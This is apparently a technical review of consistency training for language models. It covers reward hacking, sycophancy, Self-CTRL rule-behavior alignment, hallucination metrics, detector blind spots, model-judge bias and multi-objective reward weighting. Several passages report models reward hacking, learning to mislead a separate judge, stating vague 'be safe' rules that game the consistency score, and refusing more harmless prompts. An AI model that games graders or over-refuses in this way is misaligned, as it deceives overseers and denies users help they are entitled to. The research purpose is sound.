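The inequality means that choosing the highest-scoring answer shifts the scores upward. If $\eta$ never decreases as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be faulty as a random one, and increasing $k$ never makes a fault less likely. If $\eta$ never increases as the score rises, the chosen answer is no more likely to be faulty than a random one.

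Suppose half of a model's answers get a low score and 40% of those are faulty, while the other half get a high score and 60% of those are faulty. A random answer is faulty half the time. The highest-scoring of three random answers has a low score one time in eight, so it is faulty with probability $0.4/8 + 0.6 \times 7/8 = 0.575$. If both groups were faulty half the time, the highest-scoring answer would be too. As with the covariance condition for rewards, selecting by score changes how often a fault appears only if the score and the fault are related.

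In most of the cases that Africa and Mani measured, an answer's score was hardly related to whether it was faulty. When they sorted candidate answers into ten groups by score, the fault rate usually varied by less than 10 percentage points between groups. For reward hacking in the instruction-tuned 70B model with diverse decoding, it ranged from 47% to 56%. Choosing answers by score could not have moved the share of faulty training answers outside that range, which is too narrow to explain an average rise of 23 points.

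Removing selection altogether pointed the same way. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16. With a single candidate there is nothing to choose from, yet reward hacking fell by 17% under self-confidence and 22% under self-rewarding. With 16 candidates it fell by only 10% and 7%. (These must be relative changes, because the starting rate was 22.8% and a companion test with the same starting rate lists a fall of 39%.)

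Africa and Mani therefore suspect that the new training data as a whole is the cause. The answers come from a particular set of prompts and have a particular style, and fine-tuning on them can shift the model's behavior elsewhere, whichever candidate answer the method picks. Africa and Mani say there is still no full causal explanation.

The best control is greedy self-training. The model writes one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most probable next word, and then trains on those answers without scoring, filtering or revising them. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs, by 7.1 points on average, and emergent misalignment fell in 80%, by 0.8 points. Much of the improvement seems to come from training on the model's own output, without any step that enforces agreement.

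Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points under the same control but rose by 4.2 points under the consistency methods. Africa and Mani conclude that selection and revision contribute to the rise, but the evidence for this is weaker. In matched runs, only multi-view consistency differed significantly from the control, and the control also sampled its answers differently from most of the methods. The score curves for sycophancy were flat too, so the mechanism in the proposition can't be responsible. Self-refinement, which revises one draft and never chooses among candidates, had the largest average rise of the five methods, at 7.8 points.

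### Why sycophancy fell in one study and rose in the other

The most likely reason is that the studies started from different model behavior. If a model agrees with a mistaken user 40% of the time, training it on answers that do so 10% of the time lowers the rate towards 10%, while training it on answers that do so 90% of the time raises the rate. The Gemma and Gemini models usually gave sound answers when no opinion was present. Africa and Mani point out that their models were already sycophantic before consistency training, so the models' answers often contained the fault.

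This fits the self-generated answers better than it fits BCT and ACT. In the paper's example of a clean prompt for those two methods, the user only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, so the model has nothing to agree with. A model that has learned only to confirm may still answer with praise and validation, but the paper doesn't show how often this happened. The studies also differed in training method as well as starting behavior. The paper's version of BCT matches next-word probabilities across the two prompts, whereas Irpan and colleagues trained on complete answers.

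Africa and Mani also hypothesize, more broadly, that consistency training strengthens stable faults and weakens erratic ones. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed template, while the reward hacks varied a great deal. To measure this, they compared the answers of an 8B and a 70B model to the same prompts and found that the reward hacks diverged about ten times as much as the sycophantic answers. But the hypothesis is about whether a model's fault survives a change of wording, and comparing two models on the same prompts doesn't test that.

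### Making stated rules and behavior agree

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) applies the self-consistency framework, using reinforcement learning to increase agreement between the rules a model states and the way it acts. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stated that it would not produce content that promotes discrimination. It then agreed to check university applicants' personal statements for signs of "cultural fit" when a request singled out candidates from minority backgrounds.

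For each request $x$, the model writes a response $y$. In a separate conversation, it gets a question $x_{\text{meta}}$ about how it handles requests of that type and writes a rule $y_{\text{meta}}$. Eight copies of the original model then act as jurors and judge whether the response follows the rule. Each juror has different instructions, such as to favor utilitarian readings or to reject them. The consistency score $\phi$ is the average probability they assign to "yes".

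The two parts of the objective are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{behavior}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\phi \log p(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\phi \log p(y_{\text{meta}} \mid x_{\text{meta}})\big],$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{behavior}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}.$$

In these formulas, $\phi$ acts as a fixed reward. With $\lambda = 1$ only the responses change, with $\lambda = 0$ only the rules change, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ both do. The updates follow GRPO. The model samples eight candidate responses and eight candidate rules. The jury scores the responses against the model's most probable rule, and the rules against the model's most probable response.

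To measure predictability, Pres and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash guess whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, first without the stated rule and then with it. If the guesses are right with frequency $a_0$ without the rule and $a_1$ with it, the gain is

$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}.$$

A gain of 1 means the rule removes every error, and a negative gain means it misleads. HarmBench measures how often harmful requests succeed. The last column comes from 300 ordinary user prompts.

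| Training | Predictability gain | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.09 | 15.0% | 1% or 3% |
| $\lambda = 0$ (rules) | 0.81 | somewhat below 15% | 3% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ (both) | 0.66 | 3.5% | 7% |
| $\lambda = 1$ (behavior) | −0.29 | 0.5% | 10% |

The paper gives both figures for the untrained model's refusals. MMLU accuracy, measured on only 200 questions, stayed within about two points of its starting value.

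In these results, the settings that do better on safety do worse on predictability, and the mixed setting falls in between. Part of this trade-off comes from how predictability is measured. Without any rule, Gemini correctly guessed the original model's behavior 73.0% of the time and the behavior-trained model's 78.5% of the time. Combined with the gains in the table, this implies that accuracy with the rule was about 71% before training and 72% after. The model was about as predictable with its rules as before, but it became easier to predict without them, which left the rules less to add and lowered the gain.

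The cost in harmless refusals is more straightforward. Behavior training nearly eliminated successful attacks, and the model then refused one ordinary prompt in ten.

Training only a model's stated rules makes them match its behavior more closely, but doesn't necessarily improve that behavior. In the admissions example, the rule changed to forbid only severe content, such as instructions for suicide or recipes for explosives. The model still offered to assess the applicants for cultural fit, but this no longer broke the rule, so the consistency score rose from 0 to 1. With behavior training, the model kept a rule against discriminatory content and refused the request.

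The jury did not check the rules strictly. It was instructed to answer "no" if a rule was irrelevant to the request. But when a user asked for a policy giving an AI assistant final say over a company's priorities, the jury gave the maximum score to a rule about hacking credit cards and describing suicide methods.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit of behavior training depends on the stated rule. Pres and colleagues trained a comparison model using a judge that saw the request and response, but no stated rule, and decided whether the model would endorse the response. In a test where Gemini wrote new requests on either side of the stated boundary, this model did slightly better than the one trained to follow its rules. Training the rules themselves made a much larger difference on this test. The model refused 92% of the requests its rule implied it should refuse, up from 36%.

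### Empty consistency

A model can be perfectly consistent but useless if it claims to refuse everything and then does so, or if it states a rule so vague that any behavior fits. Pres and colleagues encountered the second problem in early versions of the training, when the model often ended up reporting that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. That may have been true by the model's own understanding of safety, but users couldn't tell from this which requests it would refuse.

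The scoring method rewards vague rules. A jury that checks whether a response complies with a rule can give the rule "be safe" full marks whether the model answers or refuses. Scoring rules on how well they predict the response would penalize vague ones, because a rule that allows both outcomes can give each a probability of only one half.

Another experiment in the same paper shows the difference. The model learned to imitate flips of named coins and then had to state each coin's chance of heads. If a share $q$ of its own flips are heads and it states $p$, the score is

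$$\phi = q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is highest when $p = q$. For a coin with $q = 0.9$, the honest answer scores −0.33 and the noncommittal answer 0.5 scores −0.69. On ten coins that the consistency training had not covered, $R^2$ between the stated and actual biases rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers tried to score refusal rules by prediction as well, but the jurors' probabilities varied too little to train on.

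They used other defenses against vague rules. They asked the model to specify what it will not produce, what it will produce, and under what conditions. They also merged overlapping principles into ten distinct categories, so that one general statement could not cover them all. The jurors' conflicting moral views help too, since a vague rule is more likely to divide them.

Against blanket refusal, they added an engagement reward whenever training changed the model's behavior:

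$$r = r_{\text{jury}} + 0.4\, r_{\text{engage}}.$$

A judge awards the second term for a genuine attempt to help, or for a refusal that the stated rule requires. The table shows the rewards assuming that all the judges are certain and the jury gives no credit for a needless refusal that breaks the rule.

| Response | Jury | Engagement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| helps, and the rule allows it | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
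| refuses, although the rule allows help | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| refuses, and the rule requires it | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| helps, although the rule forbids it | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Without the engagement reward, helping and refusing would earn the same whenever the rule allows help, and refusing would be the safer choice whenever the rule was unclear. With it, a needless refusal earns 0.4 less than helping. But the engagement reward depends on the rule, so if the rule required refusing everything, every refusal would still earn 1.4.

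Continued instruction tuning addresses that gap. Every training step that changed behavior also included a supervised loss, with a weight of 0.25, on examples from a set of 5,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. A model that refused everything would give those answers a low probability and incur a large loss, whatever its stated rule. When training changed only the responses or only the rules, a further penalty kept the other close to the original model's.

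These measures match the two remedies in the position paper by Pres and colleagues, which were to add an ordinary objective and to limit how far the model drifts from its starting point. In *Self-CTRL*, every run with $\lambda$ above 0 used both the engagement reward and the instruction tuning, so their separate effects are unknown. Refusals of harmless prompts still rose with both.

The same method worked less well on Qwen3-8B. This model complied with nearly all the training requests, and its jury was close to unanimous from the first step. With so few refusals, a rule that specified exactly when to refuse could score no better than a vague one. Training the rules made the model only slightly more predictable, and they remained a poor guide to what it would refuse. Training that changed behavior made Qwen safer on HarmBench, but the model also refused more harmless prompts. Pres and colleagues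 recommend adding requests near the boundary between refusing and answering, so that the training data includes both, but they have not yet tested this.

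## Measuring what one objective costs another

A model that loses accuracy during consistency training may have lost it for reasons other than the consistency reward, such as the choice of prompts or the length of the run. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers can train several copies of one starting model on the same prompts, for the same number of updates, and change only the reward.

| Training | Accuracy | Consistency |
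|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 60% |
| accuracy reward only | 60% | 66% |
| consistency reward only | 47% | 85% |
| both rewards | 56% | 82% |

The run with both rewards did better than the starting model on both measures, so it involved no trade-off by the earlier definition. But it was 4 points less accurate and 16 points more consistent than the accuracy-only run. This second comparison shows the effect of adding the consistency reward, because the accuracy-only run is a control that was trained for just as long without it. The consistency-only run also needs a control. One option is to train on a model's own unselected answers, as Africa and Mani did.

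Each row should also be an average over several random seeds. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so chance could easily produce a 4-point gap. With five runs of each kind, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.9 points. Adding test questions doesn't reduce the variation between seeds, because it comes from training.

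Researchers need to test each objective separately, on questions they did not use for training or for choosing when to stop. The stopping point matters because accuracy can rise and then collapse, as it did under majority voting. Researchers can fix the stopping point in advance or publish the scores from the whole training run.

### Consistency and false answers can rise together

Suppose researchers ask a model 100 yes-or-no questions in two wordings each, for a total of 200 replies. For simplicity, suppose also that the model either answers both wordings of a question or abstains on both. An inconsistent pair therefore contains one right answer and one wrong one. Runs A and B are two possible outcomes of training.

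| | Before | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions consistently right | 40 | 50 | 25 |
| Questions consistently wrong | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| Questions answered inconsistently | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Questions abstained on | 15 | 5 | 45 |
| Consistency, among questions answered | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| Correct replies | 110 | 110 | 60 |
| False replies | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| False replies as a share of all replies | 30% | 40% | 25% |
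| False replies as a share of attempted answers | 35% | 42% | 45% |
| False replies as a share of replies that were not correct | 67% | 89% | 36% |

In run A, consistency rises by 24 points and accuracy stays at 55%, but the number of false replies grows by a third. Someone who looked only at accuracy and consistency would conclude that the training had no downside.

In run B, the hallucination rate falls from 30% to 25% if the denominator is all replies, but rises from 35% to 45% if it is attempted answers. Both are true. The model makes fewer false statements because it answers less often, and the answers it does give are less reliable. If $C$ is the number of correct answers, $W$ the number of wrong ones and $N$ the number of questions, the two rates are related by

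$$\frac{W}{N} = \frac{C+W}{N} \times \frac{W}{C+W}.$$

The first factor on the right is coverage, the share of questions the model attempts. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports both rates alongside coverage, which removes the ambiguity.

The last row of the table uses a third denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 factual questions, calculates the hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right. The rate was 81% for GPT-5 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and Haiku 16%. Leaving out partly correct answers, these figures imply that about 56% of GPT-5's attempted answers were wrong, and about 58% of Haiku's. Haiku was much better at holding back when it didn't know, but the answers it gave were no more likely to be true.

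Accuracy alone can hide differences just as large. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave descriptions that matched the reference 38.8% of the time, but Llama, which abstained more often, had a hallucination rate of 30.0%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma.

A real test would also need a category for questions that the model answers in one wording but not in the other.

### Prompt multiplicity

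In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) made a similar count for 16 open models released between 2021 and 2024, using eight benchmarks of factual questions. They kept each question's content the same but, depending on the benchmark, shuffled the answer options, reordered the worked examples in the prompt, or paraphrased the text.

The prompt variations hardly changed overall accuracy but often changed the answers to individual questions. The researchers call this effect prompt multiplicity and measure it in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of questions on which at least two of the prompts lead to different answers. Self-consistency is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer to a given question. If it is at least 0.8, the researchers treat the model's answer to that question as independent of the prompt.

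On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, ambiguity was between 50% and 61% for five of the six models in the main comparison and 31% for the sixth, Llama3-8B-Instruct. Llama2-13B-Chat had almost the same accuracy as Llama3-8B-Instruct (34.8% and 34.6%, respectively) but an ambiguity of 60.5%. The accuracy of Llama2-13B-Chat varied between prompts with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, so someone who repeated the benchmark with new prompts and looked only at overall accuracy would have thought the model was very stable.

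Ambiguity is a strict measure. If nine of ten prompts lead to the same answer and one does not, the question counts as ambiguous, even though 36 of the 45 pairs of prompts agree. Adding prompts can raise ambiguity but never lower it, so a comparison before and after training has to use the same set of prompts.

Most errors on TruthfulQA were the same whatever the prompt, while many on Med-HALT changed with it. A consistency reward would therefore have much more to change on a test like Med-HALT, whether that raised or lowered accuracy. Supplying retrieved documents reduced errors overall, but some consistently wrong answers became inconsistent because rewording the prompt often retrieved different documents.

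### Detectors that measure agreement

Many hallucination detectors work without an answer key by estimating how uncertain the model is. Ganesh and colleagues tested four of them on three benchmarks. For each model, they compared the average detector scores of correct and incorrect answers. They then compared the average scores of consistent answers, which did not depend on the prompt, and inconsistent answers, which did. Across the 16 models, the scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and benchmark, but between correct and incorrect answers in only six. The test compares averages, so it may understate what the detectors can do, and the researchers did not include the most recent methods.

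Semantic entropy is a widely used detector of this type. It samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning and computes

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If all the answers mean the same thing, $H$ is 0 and the detector raises no alarm, even if they are all wrong.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, one detector, semantic entropy, scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones.

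Repeated errors are not rare. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave the same output ten times out of ten for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that within long answers, semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a series. The claims that followed another were nearly four times as numerous as the first ones.

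This makes such a detector a poor way to evaluate consistency training, which can replace varying errors with repeated ones. In run A above, two contradictory replies have an entropy of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and two matching replies have an entropy of 0. Average entropy over the answered questions falls from 0.24 to 0.07. By this measure, hallucination has dropped by 70%, although the number of false replies has risen from 60 to 80. The detector is also less useful after training, because the model is now consistently wrong on 35 questions instead of 15. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* instead trains models to vary their answers when they are uncertain, so that a detector can catch more of their errors.

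An answer key can identify errors that a model repeats. Without one, a second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. When Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama3.1-70B also repeated that answer in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues trained an error detector on the internal activations of the model that wrote the answer, then added the activations of a second model reading that answer. Adding the second model raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama3.1-8B's repeated errors on science questions.

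### Testing "not", "and" and "or"

Agreement across wordings doesn't test whether a model can combine statements. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, define a measure for each of the three basic logical operators. Let $M(p)$ be 1 if the model accepts statement $p$ and 0 if it rejects it. The model is consistent if

$$M(\text{not } p) = 1 - M(p),$$
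$$M(p \text{ and } q) = \min\big(M(p), M(q)\big),$$
$$M(p \text{ or } q) = \max\big(M(p), M(q)\big).$$

The score for each operator is the share of test cases that satisfy its equation. In one case, Llama2-7B accepted the claim that Brazil competes in artistic gymnastics and that the sport was part of the 2012 Summer Olympics, but rejected the first part on its own.

A model can satisfy these equations without being right, as in the albatross example. A model that accepts every statement passes every "and" and "or" test but fails every "not" test, so the three scores should be reported together.

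The "not" test doesn't check whether the model understands the word "not", because Ghosh and colleagues make the opposite of a fact by substituting a false object. For example, they replace Hanoi with an Iranian village in a statement about the capital of Vietnam. In another pair, each statement names a different film as the winner of the same award. Accepting both is a factual error, but it is a contradiction only if just one film can have won.

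The resulting score also adds little to accuracy. If $a$ is the average accuracy over both statements in a pair and $w$ is the share of pairs in which the model gets both wrong, then

$$\text{consistency} = 2a - 1 + 2w.$$

Llama2-13B, for instance, had an accuracy of 0.90 and a consistency of 0.81 on one dataset, so $w$ is about 0.5%. By the same calculation, $w$ is at most about 1% across all three models and all three datasets, before and after training. Consistently wrong pairs, which count toward consistency but not accuracy, were rare in this test, probably because the prompt supplied the relevant facts.

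### Pareto frontiers and averages

To draw a Pareto frontier, researchers plot each training run as a point, with one objective on each axis, and remove every point that another run beats on one objective and at least equals on the other. The remaining points form the frontier. In the first table of this section, the starting model is removed because the run with both rewards beats it on both measures, while the three trained models stay. A method that reached 54% accuracy and 80% consistency would also be removed, since the run with both rewards reached 56% and 82%.

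A run on the frontier may still be worse than the starting model on one objective. The consistency-only run, for example, is on the frontier because no other run is as consistent, but it is less accurate than the starting model. The starting model should therefore stay on the plot as a reference point.

In the *AA-Omniscience* results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but Grok 4 had a lower hallucination rate (64% versus 81%), so it was the better choice on these two measures. Neither Grok 4 nor Claude 4.5 Haiku beat the other on both measures.

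Sampling error makes a frontier look better than it is, because lucky runs are more likely to end up on it. Repeating the selected runs with new seeds gives a fairer estimate. A two-axis plot can also leave out other drawbacks, such as shorter answers or more refusals.

A combined score can hide a loss on one objective. In the first table, the average of accuracy and consistency rises from 55% for the starting model to 66% for the consistency-only run, even though accuracy falls by 3 points. Jackson and colleagues combine their two measures by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. They note that a model that abstained on every question would score 0 and rank fourth among the 36 models tested. Africa and Mani's count of improved runs can also hide large losses.

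Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned three models on true and false statements, using supervised learning without reinforcement learning, and average consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.88. Despite the higher average, consistency on "or" statements fell in all four tests of the two smaller models. On one dataset, Llama2-7B's consistency on these statements fell from 0.83 to 0.77 while its accuracy on them rose from 0.78 to 0.81. On another, its consistency fell from 0.95 to 0.78.

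The 0.95 may have come from the model accepting nearly every statement, true or false. Before training, Llama2-7B correctly judged 75% of the "or" statements and 26% of the "and" statements in that dataset. A model that accepts everything would get 75% and 25% if each combination of true and false parts is equally common.

### Sampling error

A test uses a limited number of questions, and a different selection would have given a different score. For right-or-wrong questions, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

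$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the score and $n$ the number of questions. With 62% accuracy on 200 questions, the standard error is 3.4 points and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 6.7 points. So a change of less than two points on a test of this size, like the one for *Self-CTRL*, doesn't rule out a larger loss.

The margin of error is even wider for the difference between two separate scores. If accuracy was 62% before training and 60% after, treating the scores as independent gives a margin of 9.6 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a loss of 11.6 points to a gain of 7.6.

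A paired comparison is more precise because both models answer the same questions, and most questions are easy for both or hard for both. Only the questions on which they differ matter. Suppose the trained model gets 14 questions wrong that the starting model got right, and 10 right that the starting model got wrong. The difference is again 2 points, but its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{200}\sqrt{14 + 10 - \frac{(14-10)^2}{200}} \approx 0.024,$$

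which gives a margin of 4.8 points. The true change is then probably between a loss of 6.8 points and a gain of 2.8. That is half as wide but still compatible with a serious loss. If the models continued to differ on 12% of questions, it would take about 1,150 questions to reduce the margin to 2 points. Without pairing, it would take about 4,500.

Averaging several answers to each question reduces the part of the error that comes from randomness in the model's output. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates the smallest significant difference between two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, as 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. Wang also compares two training runs from the same checkpoint on 500 software problems. The difference between them was 1.7 standard errors in a paired comparison,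 below the usual significance threshold of 1.96, and rose to 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints.

Consistency tests ask about the same fact several times, so five paraphrases of 40 questions do not count as 200 independent questions. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates the error. It also compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and fixes in advance how small a change must be to count as negligible. With a limit of 2 points, researchers could rule out a meaningful loss only if the whole confidence interval for the change lay above −2.

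Comparing many runs on many tests also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, about one in 20 comparisons will look significant even if nothing has changed. *evalci* (2026), a software library, corrects for the number of comparisons and calculates how many questions a test needs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired analysis to more than two models, which suits a design with four kinds of run.

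### Errors of model judges

More questions don't help if the grader is biased. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a model judge by two numbers: its sensitivity $q_1$, the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

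$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, a true accuracy of 50% appears as 60%, and a true accuracy of 60% appears as 66%. The judge overstates both scores and shrinks the difference from 10 points to 6. Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction,

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1},$$

and researchers can estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from a sample of answers that people have also graded.

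Training can change the judge's error rates by changing how the model writes. Suppose true accuracy falls from 50% to 45%, but wrong answers become more convincing, so the judge now rejects only half of them. The reported score rises from 60% to 68%. Applying the correction with the old error rates increases the apparent gain from 8 points to 13. With the new error rates, the correction gives the true accuracy of 45%.

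In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a reversal of this kind on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the apparent gap to 33.0 points. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly showed Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and making weaker claims when they are low or differ between models.

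The risk is greater if the judge also supplied the reward, because training then favors answers the judge wrongly accepts. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that models could reach nearly the maximum score from the judge used in training while their scores from a separate judge fell, and that some models learned to mislead the separate judge as well. A new judge is therefore a useful but insufficient check.

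Human grading of a random sample of answers from both the starting and the trained model is safer, but detecting small losses requires a large sample. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a 95% interval narrower than 10 points needs about 200 human-graded answers, even with unlimited test questions. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so narrowing it to 4 points (2 either way) would take about 1,250.

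## Weights, constraints and limits on model drift

When training for consistency lowers accuracy, developers can change what they reward, for example by giving a consistency bonus only to correct answers. They can also keep the same rewards and change how training optimizes them. The simplest way is to try different fixed weights, but each setting requires a training run, and the developer has to decide how much gain in consistency justifies losing a point of accuracy. If the accuracy weight $w_f$ is twice the consistency weight $w_c$, training will trade one point of accuracy for any gain of more than two points in consistency. Fixed weights also don't adjust when the model has learned to satisfy one reward but not the other.

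### Changing the weights during training

Once nearly every response earns a reward, the remaining differences between rollouts are mostly noise, but that noise still affects the advantages. In this example, the model already earns close to the maximum consistency reward and has just begun to earn the accuracy reward.

| Rollout | Consistency | Accuracy | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage, before its batch step | GRPO with SAW |
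|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.32 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.63 | 0.84 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Only rollout 1 has any accuracy, yet GRPO and GDPO both favor rollout 2. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, use examples like this one to argue for weights that follow each reward's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean:

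$$\mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad \omega_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}.$$

Here the coefficients are 0.02 for consistency and 1.73 for accuracy, so accuracy gets almost 99% of the weight and rollout 1 ranks first. In real training, SAW calculates the coefficients over the whole batch at every step.

For a pass-or-fail reward that the model earns with probability $p$, the coefficient is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. It is 1 at a 50% success rate, 0.33 at 90% and 0.10 at 99%. A reward therefore loses influence as the model masters it, but regains some if performance slips. However, scores can also have a small spread when the model hasn't mastered the task. If every response scores 0.5 for accuracy, the coefficient is zero and accuracy gets no weight. The researchers acknowledge that adding a constant to a reward also changes its coefficient.

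SAW's gains are small. On tool calling, it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 0.1 points with GRPO and 1.0 with GDPO. On summarisation, the combined score for quality and conciseness rose from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 with GRPO, but the same Gemini model produced both the training rewards and the test scores. SAW added less than 3% to the time per training step, whereas a competing method that computes a separate gradient for each reward added 159–189%.

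In the tool-calling runs, the correctness reward levelled off first, so SAW shifted weight from correctness to format. Accuracy did not fall, but a developer who cares more about correctness would still have to specify that through fixed priority weights, which SAW multiplies by its own. The developer then has to choose an exchange rate between the rewards again. He et al. tested only two rewards at a time.

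### Dropping rollouts on which objectives conflict

A rollout can earn a high total while doing badly on the objective that matters most at that moment. In *MOA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed such rollouts from the update. They trained models to play characters, and GPT-4o scored the responses on basic dialogue, knowledge of the character and style. These scores can conflict because long answers with bullet points tend to show more knowledge but sound less like the character.

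For each reward $d$, MOA fits a straight line to its recent averages and predicts the current one. The amount by which the actual average exceeds the prediction, $u_d$, sets the weight:

$$w_d = \frac{e^{\beta u_d}}{\sum_j e^{\beta u_j}}.$$

MOA uses the reward with the largest weight as the "pivot". For example, if accuracy has a weight of 0.55 and consistency has a weight of 0.45, accuracy is the pivot. MOA then keeps the largest set of rollouts that have the same order when ranked by the pivot as when ranked by the weighted total, and gives all the others an advantage of zero.

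| Rollout | Accuracy | Consistency | Weighted total | Advantage without dropping | MOA advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.565 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.455 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.345 | −1.52 | −1.52 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.505 | 0.46 | 0 |

Rollout 4 is the least accurate, but its perfect consistency gives it the second-highest total. Without the dropping step, training would reinforce it.

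This protects accuracy only while accuracy is the pivot. When consistency is rising faster than its trend, MOA drops accurate but inconsistent rollouts instead. MOA chooses the pivot by recent progress, not by the developer's priorities. It favors rewards that have just begun to improve faster, whereas SAW favors those that still vary a lot relative to their mean. The paper proves that MOA's weights speed up learning, but the proof assumes the rewards' gradients are orthogonal, which rules out the conflicts MOA is meant to handle.

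In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, dropping rollouts raised the average score on RoleMRC, a role-playing benchmark, from 0.56 to 0.58. The score for following the higher-priority instruction rose from 0.68 to 0.75, but the score for staying within the character's knowledge fell from 0.47 to 0.44. MOA's much larger lead over GRPO on Qwen3-8B, 0.75 to 0.59, came mostly from other changes. Without the pivot or the dropping, Qwen3-8B still reached 0.71 when it wrote out its reasoning and was trained partly on GPT-4o's answers.

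### Removing the part of a gradient that opposes another

Gradient projection works on the model's parameters instead of on individual rollouts. As before, let $g_f$ and $g_c$ be the directions in which a small step raises accuracy and consistency fastest. If their inner product is negative, each objective's step hurts the other. When accuracy has priority, the method removes from $g_c$ the part that points against $g_f$:

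$$g_c' = g_c - \frac{g_f \cdot g_c}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}\, g_f,$$

and then updates along $g_f + g_c'$. A symmetric version, from a 2020 method called PCGrad, also removes from $g_f$ the part that opposes $g_c$.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with $g_f = (1, 0)$ and $g_c = (-2, 3)$. The inner product is −2, so the projection adds $2g_f$ to $g_c$ and gives $g_c' = (0, 3)$. The last two columns show how fast each objective changes for a small step.

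| Update | Direction | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain sum | (−1, 3) | −1 | +11 |
| accuracy has priority | (1, 3) | +1 | +7 |
| symmetric | (0.69, 3.46) | +0.69 | +9 |

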